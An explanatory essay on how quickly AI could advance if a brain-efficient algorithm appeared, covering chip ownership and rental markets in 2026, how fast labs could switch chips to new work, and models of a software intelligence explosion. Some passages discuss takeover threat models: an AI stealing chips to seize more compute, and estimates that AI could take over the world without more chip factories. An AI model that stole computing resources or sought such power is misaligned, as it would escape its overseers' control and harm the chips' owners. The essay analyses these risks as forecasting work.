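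Jumps of more than a hundred years appeared in 11 of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, for example, could send a short message far faster than any ship, but it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. A ship would have been quicker for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Effective AI labor is closer to a measure of how well a product does its job, though six trends are too few to establish a rule.

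*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a jump that resembles a compute overhang more closely. Airplanes became steadily faster after 1903, but they couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first to do so traveled about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. Sixteen years of improvement in speed had become useful for crossing the ocean all at once. AI chips could likewise keep improving until a new algorithm lets them do work they couldn't do before. But observers could measure how close airplanes' range was to the distance required, whereas nobody can measure how close researchers are to an algorithm they haven't found.

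Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, show that switching to a different class of material can bring sudden progress. Their highest working temperature rose gradually after 1911, and physicists thought theory ruled out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a superconductor in an unexpected class of ceramics. The following year, a related material worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The steady progress of the older materials had given little reason to expect this. By 1988, other ceramics worked at up to about 125 kelvin.

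In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that it is rare for a very profitable technology to appear suddenly when people could have invented it many years earlier. He offers several exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat that drew attention in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The first three show that people can overlook a workable idea for years, but nothing like today's AI industry was searching for any of them. None of the four could take over human work in general, so they provide little evidence of what would happen after the discovery of a technology that could.

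Nuclear chain reactions are the most useful comparison. They required advances in physics, and Byrnes suggests that a missing piece of theory may be holding back brain-like AI in the same way. Grace adds that people recognized nuclear weapons were possible only when it was already worth spending huge sums to build them. The first bombs had about 4,500 times the explosive power of the same weight of TNT, while chemical explosives had improved only about fourfold in a thousand years. The Manhattan Project still cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and had to build factories to produce the bomb material, whereas a brain-efficient algorithm that ran well on existing chips would not need new factories.

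## How fast could a new algorithm take over chips already in use?

A lab as large as OpenAI could probably put a brain-efficient algorithm on enough chips for a million human-level AIs within a week. A new company that found the same algorithm might start with a few thousand. About 40 million H100e should be running by the end of 2026, enough for 12 million human-level AIs at the central value of B, but each company controls only a fraction of them.

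### Who has the chips?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from cloud companies.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest American AI developers were using in December 2025. The table converts these estimates into brain-equivalents, assuming the chips run at 30 per cent of peak speed.

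| Lab | Computing power in use (H100e) | Instances at B = 10^14 | Instances at B = 10^15 | Instances at B = 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 5.2 million | 520,000 | 5,200 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 4.7 million | 470,000 | 4,700 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 3.6 million | 360,000 | 3,600 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 3.0 million | 300,000 | 3,000 |
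| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 1.8 million | 180,000 | 1,800 |
| All five | 6.13 million | 18 million | 1.8 million | 18,000 |

At peak speed, OpenAI's chips would amount to 1.7 million brain-equivalents if B is 10^15 and 17 million if B is 10^14. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because outsiders don't know what share of its parent company's chips each lab gets. DeepMind's 90 per cent interval runs from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100e.

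Together, the five labs used 38 per cent of the chips then running if installation takes one quarter, or about half if it takes two. OpenAI's share was 11 to 15 per cent. That share has probably grown since, because OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to roughly quadruple again during the year. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e by the end of 2026, or 17 per cent of the chips running.

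A lab can't switch all its chips to a new algorithm without interrupting its other work. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing for research and training, and the other half to serve around a billion users. If the split is still the same, OpenAI could switch 3.5 million H100e to the new algorithm without cutting off any customers, and run about a million instances at the central value of B.

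### What is an hour on a chip worth?

Anyone else would have to persuade the present users to give up their chips, usually by paying more. In mid-October 2026, the average price of an H100 in completed rentals was $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If one H100 could run one worker whose work is worth $50 an hour, a company with the algorithm could offer several times those prices and still make a large profit.

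If many companies had the algorithm, they would bid up the price of an hour on a chip to nearly the value of the work done in that hour, and most of the gain would go to the chips' owners. A company that kept the algorithm to itself would only have to outbid the chips' existing users.

The result depends on B, because an instance may need more or less than one chip. The next table assumes the $2.74 price, a speed of 30 per cent of peak and work worth $50 an hour.

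| B (FLOP/s) | H100s per instance | Rent for one instance-hour | Break-even rent per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.033 | $0.09 | $1,500 |
| 10^14 | 0.33 | $0.91 | $150 |
| 10^15 | 3.3 | $9 | $15 |
| 10^17 | 333 | $913 | $0.15 |

The new AI could pay today's rent only if B is below about 5 × 10^15. If B is 10^17, nearly all the chips would stay with their present users. At the central value, an instance costs $9 to rent, well above the $2 calculated earlier for a company that owns its chips. The difference is what the shortage adds to the price, plus the owner's other costs and profit.

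Not every instance could earn the $50 either. Twelve million instances would work as many hours as 50 million full-time employees, and customers would run out of $50 tasks long before every instance was busy. Rents would settle at the value of the least useful work still worth running.

### Busy chips and the 2026 shortage

Companies already pay a lot for chips to run existing AI. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, largely because of demand for AI agents. By March it was almost impossible to rent recent Nvidia chips for any length of time. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for just 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and some customers were dividing up their clusters and subletting them. In September, 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료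 22%↑* that the hourly price of an H100 on one trading platform had risen 22 per cent in a month, to $3.28, as companies that couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones.

SemiAnalysis thinks AI tools can be worth five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before users cut back. If that ratio applied to the chips, a typical user could afford $14 to $27 for an hour on an H100, which is at least as much as operators of the new AI could pay at the central value of B. The new AI would still displace uses that are barely worth today's rent, but it could take over most chips only if B were lower or its work were worth more than $50 an hour.

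There is still an overhang when existing chips are fully used. If a chip produces $3 worth of work an hour with an existing model and could produce $15 worth with a new algorithm, switching would add $12 an hour. An idle chip would add the full $15. Giving up the old work greatly reduces the gain only if existing AI is already nearly as productive as the new kind.

Companies can also rent chips from each other when none are idle. By May 2026, xAI had agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Second Thoughts suggests that xAI couldn't make use of Colossus 1. Anthropic's total spending on computing reportedly doubled, from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. A company whose product was in high demand could thus expand quickly during a shortage, though doubling its spending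 in three months is far slower than taking over the world's chips in a week.

### A week, a month and a year

Long contracts are the main obstacle for a newcomer. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, summarizes newer SemiAnalysis data. For most of 2026, buyers reserved almost all new chips under contracts of up to five years, and hardly anyone could rent for less than three years.

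Contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10 per cent in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand, and rental prices for other chips support this explanation. In the last week of November, rents for the H100, H200 and B200 rose while the B300's fell to $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

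A newcomer in December 2026 could therefore get more chips than one in March. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says prices are falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast connections, but still rising for large, tightly connected ones. Small clusters would suit a brain-efficient algorithm at the central value of B, since running an instance would take only a few chips and a two-week training run would take about 2,800 H100s. Small clusters would be less suitable if each set of weights took up 100 TB and had to be spread over more than a thousand chips.

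A newcomer would have to wait for larger amounts. Buyers can now book 20,000 GB300s from February 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100e. SpaceX is also offering about 50,000 H200s from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, because Anthropic may not renew its lease on them, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Together, these chips could run 30,000 instances at B = 10^15.

Over a year, two further sources could provide around 900 megawatts of capacity. Nvidia and several cloud companies are adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and about 300 megawatts have lost their foreign tenants because of new American export rules. At SemiAnalysis' figure of 24,000 GB300s per 50 megawatts, the total would be about 430,000 chips, or 1.1 million H100e.

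The next table compares a newcomer with a lab of OpenAI's size at the end of 2026. It assumes that the newcomer can find one 5,000-GPU cluster immediately and later outbid everyone else for the capacity just described. The lab begins with its research chips, then adds the chips serving its customers. The lab's one-year figure assumes 12 gigawatts of GB300s, based on OpenAI's forecast that its data centers will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

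| Time after discovery | Newcomer, H100e | Newcomer, instances at B = 10^15 | Large lab, H100e | Large lab, instances at B = 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 12,500 | 3,800 | 3.5 million | 1 million |
| One to two months | 100,000 | 30,000 | 7 million | 2.1 million |
| A year | 1.1 million | 320,000 | 14 million | 4.3 million |

The newcomer's figures could be too high because other buyers want the same chips. SpaceX itself is trying to rent GB300s to run its Grok models so it can use Colossus 2 for training. Musk will consider only chips that are already switched on.

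Some leased chips would also become available sooner than others. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, once all the promised capacity is available, but the agreement can end with 90 days' notice after early 2027. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under a contract that lasts until June 2029.

Money is a smaller problem for a company that can show its AI works. Renting the 20,000 GB300s and 50,000 H200s at the prices above would cost about $340 million a month. Thirty thousand instances each doing $50 worth of work an hour would earn $1.1 billion a month, which could pay for more chips. But the company would need some money before it earned any, since cloud providers now often ask for more than 20 per cent of a long contract in advance. It would also need customers with enough work to give the AIs. Even if the extra demand didn't raise prices, renting all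 40 million H100e at $2.74 an hour would cost $960 billion a year, about as much as the industry spends on AI chips and data centers.

Software is another source of delay. Epoch AI notes that different companies' chips have different strengths and weaknesses, and a program written for one type may run badly on another. Byrnes guesses that programs not adapted to their hardware run at about a twentieth of full speed. If the new algorithm ran well on Nvidia's chips, which make up at least 60 per cent of the total, but at a twentieth of full speed on the rest, the world's chips could still run about 62 per cent of the full number of instances. An individual lab could lose more. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 chips supplied about 500,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e.

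None of these contracts would stop the companies that hold the chips from running the new algorithm themselves. A lab with a five-year lease could switch programs the day it got a working copy. The discoverer could therefore reach far more chips by selling the algorithm than by renting hardware. Ownership is so concentrated that agreements with a few large companies could cover much of the stock, but the discoverer would have to trust those companies not to copy the weights. Others might also work out the method themselves. Second Thoughts considers it at least as likely that OpenAI and Anthropic would adopt a startup's new approach as that the startup would overtake them. Secrecy would therefore slow the algorithm's spread. If it were published and needed little adaptation, it could reach most of the world's chips within weeks.

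### Could earlier AI use up the opportunity?

If existing AI has already bid up the price of chips, a later system has less to gain. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) expects AI that shares its makers' goals to reduce the danger from AI that doesn't, partly by using up the "free energy", such as cheap chips, that a dangerous system might need to grow explosively. On this view, ordinary use of many AIs gradually makes the world safer by leaving fewer such resources to seize, without any single AI having to do anything dramatic.

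Higher rental prices would slow a newcomer with limited funds. With $100 million, it could rent 50,000 H100s for a month at $2.74 an hour each, but only about 9,800 at $14.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes replies that the amount of free energy depends on the abilities of whoever is looking for it. He imagines AIs of average human ability running on chips everywhere for five years before a much smarter system appears. The smarter system could still outbid them for the chips, because it could do more with each one.

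An H100 costs its owner about 64 cents an hour for the chip and electricity. At B = 10^15, renting one for an AI that did $50 worth of work an hour would be worth up to $15 an hour. Existing AI has raised the rent to $2.74, about 15 per cent of the way from the owner's cost to that limit. If the AI's work were worth $500 an hour, the limit would be $150, and existing AI would have raised the rent only about 1.4 per cent of the way.

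Byrnes also considers an AI that steals computing power instead of renting it. High rents wouldn't protect chips from theft, although owners would probably notice sooner if the stolen chips had been doing paid work. The first AI to steal some chips could use them to try to steal more. A well-behaved AI might secure every data center beforehand, but Byrnes objects that an AI able to do this would itself have been powerful enough to take over.

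Christiano's argument works best if AI improves in small steps. If the computing needed for a given job falls threefold a year, a developer one month ahead can pay only about 10 per cent more per chip than its rivals, who will soon catch up. A developer with a sudden hundredfold advantage could pay up to a hundred times as much per chip as its rivals to do the same work, even if the chips were already in full use.

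## How much faster would research go with millions of AI workers?

A hundred times as many researchers would make AI research perhaps four to ten times faster, because researchers who work in parallel often duplicate or wait for each other's work, and all of them need chips for experiments. A sudden jump in the number of AI workers therefore doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. Takeoff speed also depends on whether each improvement the AIs make helps them find the next one sooner.

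### How labor becomes progress

Suppose a lab has 10,000 human researchers, and a new algorithm lets it run a million AIs of equal skill, about as many as a lab of OpenAI's size could start within a week. Its workforce has grown a hundredfold. If progress grew in proportion, a year's worth would take less than four days. In practice, some researchers will have the same idea, and others will have to wait for a colleague's result before they can start. If output grows as the square root of the number of parallel workers, then

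speed-up = √100 = 10

and a year of progress takes about five weeks. Doubling the speed again would take four times as many workers.

The square root is only an illustration. In general, output grows as the number of workers raised to some power below 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a power of 0.6, so 100 times as many workers make research 16 times faster. Greenblatt uses 0.7, which makes it 25 times faster, in a comment on a post he wrote with Mallen about AI able to take over the world.

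These losses make the uncertainty about the brain less important. The chips projected for the end of 2026 could run between 150,000 and 1.5 billion instances, a 10,000-fold range. Under the square-root rule, the pace of research would vary only 100-fold across that range.

The need for experiments reduces the gain further. AI researchers can seldom tell whether an idea works until they have tried it on a computer, and a larger workforce doesn't bring more computers with it. A standard economic formula combines the two inputs:

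pace of progress = labor^α × compute^(1−α)

Davidson and Houlden set α to 0.5, which makes labor and compute equally important. They allow for parallel work with an exponent of 0.6, so a hundredfold workforce with the same number of chips for experiments would speed up research by a factor of 100^(0.6 × 0.5), or about 4. Greenblatt sets α to 0.6, based on his estimate that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times slower. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* expected to make 40 per cent less progress with a tenth of the compute, which implies an α of nearly 0.8.

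Speeding up researchers helps more than adding researchers, because it doesn't increase duplicated work. Davidson and Houlden calculate that having 30 times as many researchers would make progress 2.8 times faster, while having the original team think 30 times faster would make it 5.5 times faster. A lab that did both would have 900 times as much research labor and make progress 15 times faster. The hardware may not allow labs to choose speed over numbers, since an AI instance running ten times faster has to read its weights ten times as often.

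### Researchers or experiments?

These estimates assume that the lab has as many chips for experiments as before. But the AIs doing the research need chips too, and the lab can most quickly reassign those it already uses for research. The table applies Davidson and Houlden's values to a lab with 3.5 million H100e for research, assuming that B is 10^15 FLOP/s, chips run at 30 per cent of peak speed and the AIs replace 10,000 equally skilled people. A pace of 1 is the lab's pace before the discovery.

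| Share of research chips running AI researchers | AI researchers at human speed | Pace of progress | Pace with a tenth as many, each ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 400,000 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Research would go fastest if the lab used about 40 per cent of its research chips to run AI researchers and the rest for experiments. Each AI researcher would then have about five H100e for experiments, whereas each human had 350. If the lab used all its research chips to run AI researchers, it would have a million of them but no way to test their ideas. It could instead run a million AI researchers on the 3.5 million H100e that serve its customers. That would raise the pace of research fourfold without taking chips from experiments, but the lab would lose the revenue from those customers.

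A brain-efficient algorithm would also let some experiments use less compute. At the central value of B, training an AI on a human lifetime of experience takes about 2,800 H100s for two weeks. With 60 per cent of its research chips left for experiments, the lab could complete 750 such runs every two weeks. That is one run for every 530 AI researchers, so most would have to work on smaller tests or share the results.

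The formula also assumes that extra labor can always make up for scarce compute, although with diminishing returns. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, and labor and compute started out equally important, the formula would be

pace of progress = 1 / (0.5/labor + 0.5/compute)

with both inputs measured relative to their starting levels. If compute stayed at 1, ten times as much labor would raise the pace 1.8-fold and a hundred times as much would raise it 1.98-fold. Even an infinite workforce couldn't more than double it.

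Davidson and Houlden call their choice of 1 an important assumption, and the evidence for it is largely researchers' guesses. In one survey they cite, five AI researchers estimated how much overall AI progress would speed up with 900 times as much labor. Their answers ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold, with a geometric mean of 5. If these estimates are right, the elasticity can't be as low as in the second formula.

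### When does progress feed on itself?

The speed-up described so far happens once. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson examine whether progress would then keep accelerating if AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed fixed. They use "software" to mean everything except hardware, including algorithms and training data. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can do twice as much thinking, whether by running more copies of the AI or better ones.

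In one example, an AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and then about 1.1. If this second pattern continued forever, efficiency would double infinitely many times in eight months, but real software would reach some limit first.

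Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The difference lies in r, the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AIs are available to do it. It therefore lasts

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling is shorter than the last. With an r of 3 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, yet software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. A fizzle can therefore begin with a very fast year.

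Eth and Davidson estimate r from past human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. For image recognition, the best-studied case, Epoch AI estimates an r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan within fixed limits), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements that make AI more capable as well as cheaper, Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4.

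Chips became far more plentiful during the period they studied, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from larger experiments. For a world with fixed hardware, they lower r to between 0.5 and 2. AI researchers could partly compensate for the limited hardware by catching bugs before a run, stopping failed experiments early and learning more from small tests. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute.

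The other obstacle is that training a new model can take months. If training became 30 times more efficient, a lab could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective compute. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. With a brain-efficient algorithm, training might already take only two weeks. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", but that nobody can be confident either way. Greenblatt puts the chance that one is feasible at about 50 per cent.

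### How much room is left above the brain?

Davidson and Houlden turn this argument into a simulation with four uncertain inputs. The simulation begins when a lab replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times faster, and the lab's compute stays constant from then on.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
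| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Increase in pace, in doublings, when parallel labor doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The median initial speed-up is lower than the 15-fold increase from their formula, partly because weaker AIs would already have made some of the easy improvements. Their estimate of r starts at 1.4, which was measured directly for image recognition. They raise it to about 4 because better software also makes AIs smarter, then lower it to 1.2 because hardware would be fixed and improvements get harder to find. These adjustments involve a lot of judgment.

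They estimate a roughly 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and a roughly 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. They put the chance of fitting three years into four months at about 40 per cent. A year of progress here means a recent year's gains from software and chips combined. They attribute half of those gains to each, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software gains. They don't have much confidence in the exact numbers.

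At the median settings, each doubling of software initially takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before. Feedback therefore adds little to the initial eightfold jump, which amounts to about four years of overall progress per year. The more extreme results depend on a high r and a distant limit.

Davidson and Houlden use the brain to estimate how far away that limit is. They assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP, while a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24. Matching human learning would then improve efficiency by about four orders of magnitude, though they allow for a range of two to six.

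Davidson and Houlden expect another four to ten beyond the brain. A person has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. Language models learn most efficiently with about 20 tokens per weight, so by that standard the brain is far too large for the data it learns from. People also spend much of their lives learning things irrelevant to their work, and they can't copy knowledge directly from each other. Davidson and Houlden admit that these estimates rely heavily on guesswork.

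An AI that ran and learned as efficiently as a person would already have made the two to six orders of magnitude of efficiency gains available below the brain's level. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that is two to six years of progress, which would arrive all at once with the discovery. The AI would then have fewer gains left to find. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls in proportion to the remaining room for improvement. If seven of the median 11 orders of magnitude are left, r drops from 1.2 to about 0.76, and progress slows from the start. With the same initial speed-up, their formulas give roughly two years of progress in the first year instead of roughly four.

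This calculation assumes that AI would reach the brain's algorithm by continuing to improve current methods. A new kind of method might have easy improvements of its own, in which case r could start much higher, though nobody has data on r for a method that doesn't exist yet. Greenblatt and Mallen list this possibility among the ways AI could advance quickly without many more chips, and Byrnes expects something similar.

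### The skeptics

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent. He writes that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that rapid growth often levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

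Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced less than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. AI workers would also face the harder problems that remain.

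But falling productivity doesn't show that r is below 1. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of computing has historically halved about seven times for every doubling of total spending on hardware research. Each improvement took more work, as Thorstad says, but total effort grew much more slowly than performance. If chips could have done that research themselves, progress could have accelerated despite falling productivity.

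Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can become infinitely fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Experiments could be the part that can't speed up. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings and weather forecasts, so a thousandfold increase in effective compute wouldn't necessarily make an AI a thousand times more intelligent.

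Thorstad disputes claims of growth over many orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Predicting a few years of progress in one year is a much smaller claim than the ones he disputes. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, doubts even some of the shorter explosions. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that software alone was unlikely to sustain an explosion for more than one order of magnitude.

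In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil said the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of compute. Patel reports that Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. In the debate itself, Erdil put the chance of such a feedback loop at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance of the explosion above 50 per cent and thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not.

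These forecasts start from the AI of November 2026, so they include the chance that nobody automates AI research by 2029. Someone who assumed that a brain-efficient algorithm had just appeared could give a higher probability without otherwise disagreeing with Erdil.

### What AI was already doing in 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, had recently moved in the other direction. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

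A main reason was mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million reward, in 88 hours in 2026. Patel thinks AI research suits AI even better. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but an AI lab mostly wants to know which method trains a better model, which it can measure. Progress can come from persistently trying combinations of known ideas. One researcher told Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

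A critic objected that choosing a measure nobody can game is most of the work. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that several good measures exist, including how well a model predicts unfamiliar text and how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. Better scores on such tests would be useful evidence of progress, but a lab still has to use compute to get them. Mathematical proofs require no experiments, so mathematics is an imperfect guide to how much faster AI research could go.

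More direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying research inside Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other labs' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings.

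In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI accounts for less than half of the speedup. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, a lab could double its pace by doubling both inputs, but it would need about 3.5 times as much labor if its compute stayed the same. After a sudden discovery, labor would grow long before the lab could buy many more chips, so progress would speed up less than Anthropic's experience might suggest.

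AI researchers could partly make up for the shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. If they needed only half as much compute as human researchers to learn the same amount, that would have the same effect as doubling the chips available for experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, this would raise the pace of progress about 1.4-fold, in addition to any gain from extra labor.

### Limits outside AI research

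Much other work depends on things chips can't speed up. Suppose developing a new material takes a year of thinking and four years of physical tests. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would still take four years, which is only 1.25 times faster. AI could shorten it further by choosing better tests or replacing some of them with simulations, but some chemical reactions, crops and clinical trials take a fixed amount of time.

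New chips also require factories. Thorstad says that better hardware depends on mines, manufacturing plants and energy supplies, and that AI is unlikely to make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Greenblatt and Mallen expect the long lead times of chip factories to slow any takeoff that needs far more compute. But if AI surpasses the top human experts before 2040, they think there is about a 75 per cent chance that it could become powerful enough to take over the world without first being used to increase chip production more than tenfold. AI's abilities could therefore grow within months while factories and most of the economy took years to change.

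Companies may also take time to use the new workers. Patel notes that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't do a video editor's job, and says this is because current models can't learn as people do. A brain-efficient AI with continual learning could pick up a job much as a new employee does, but employers would still have to give it access to their systems, decide how far to trust it and reorganize the work around it.
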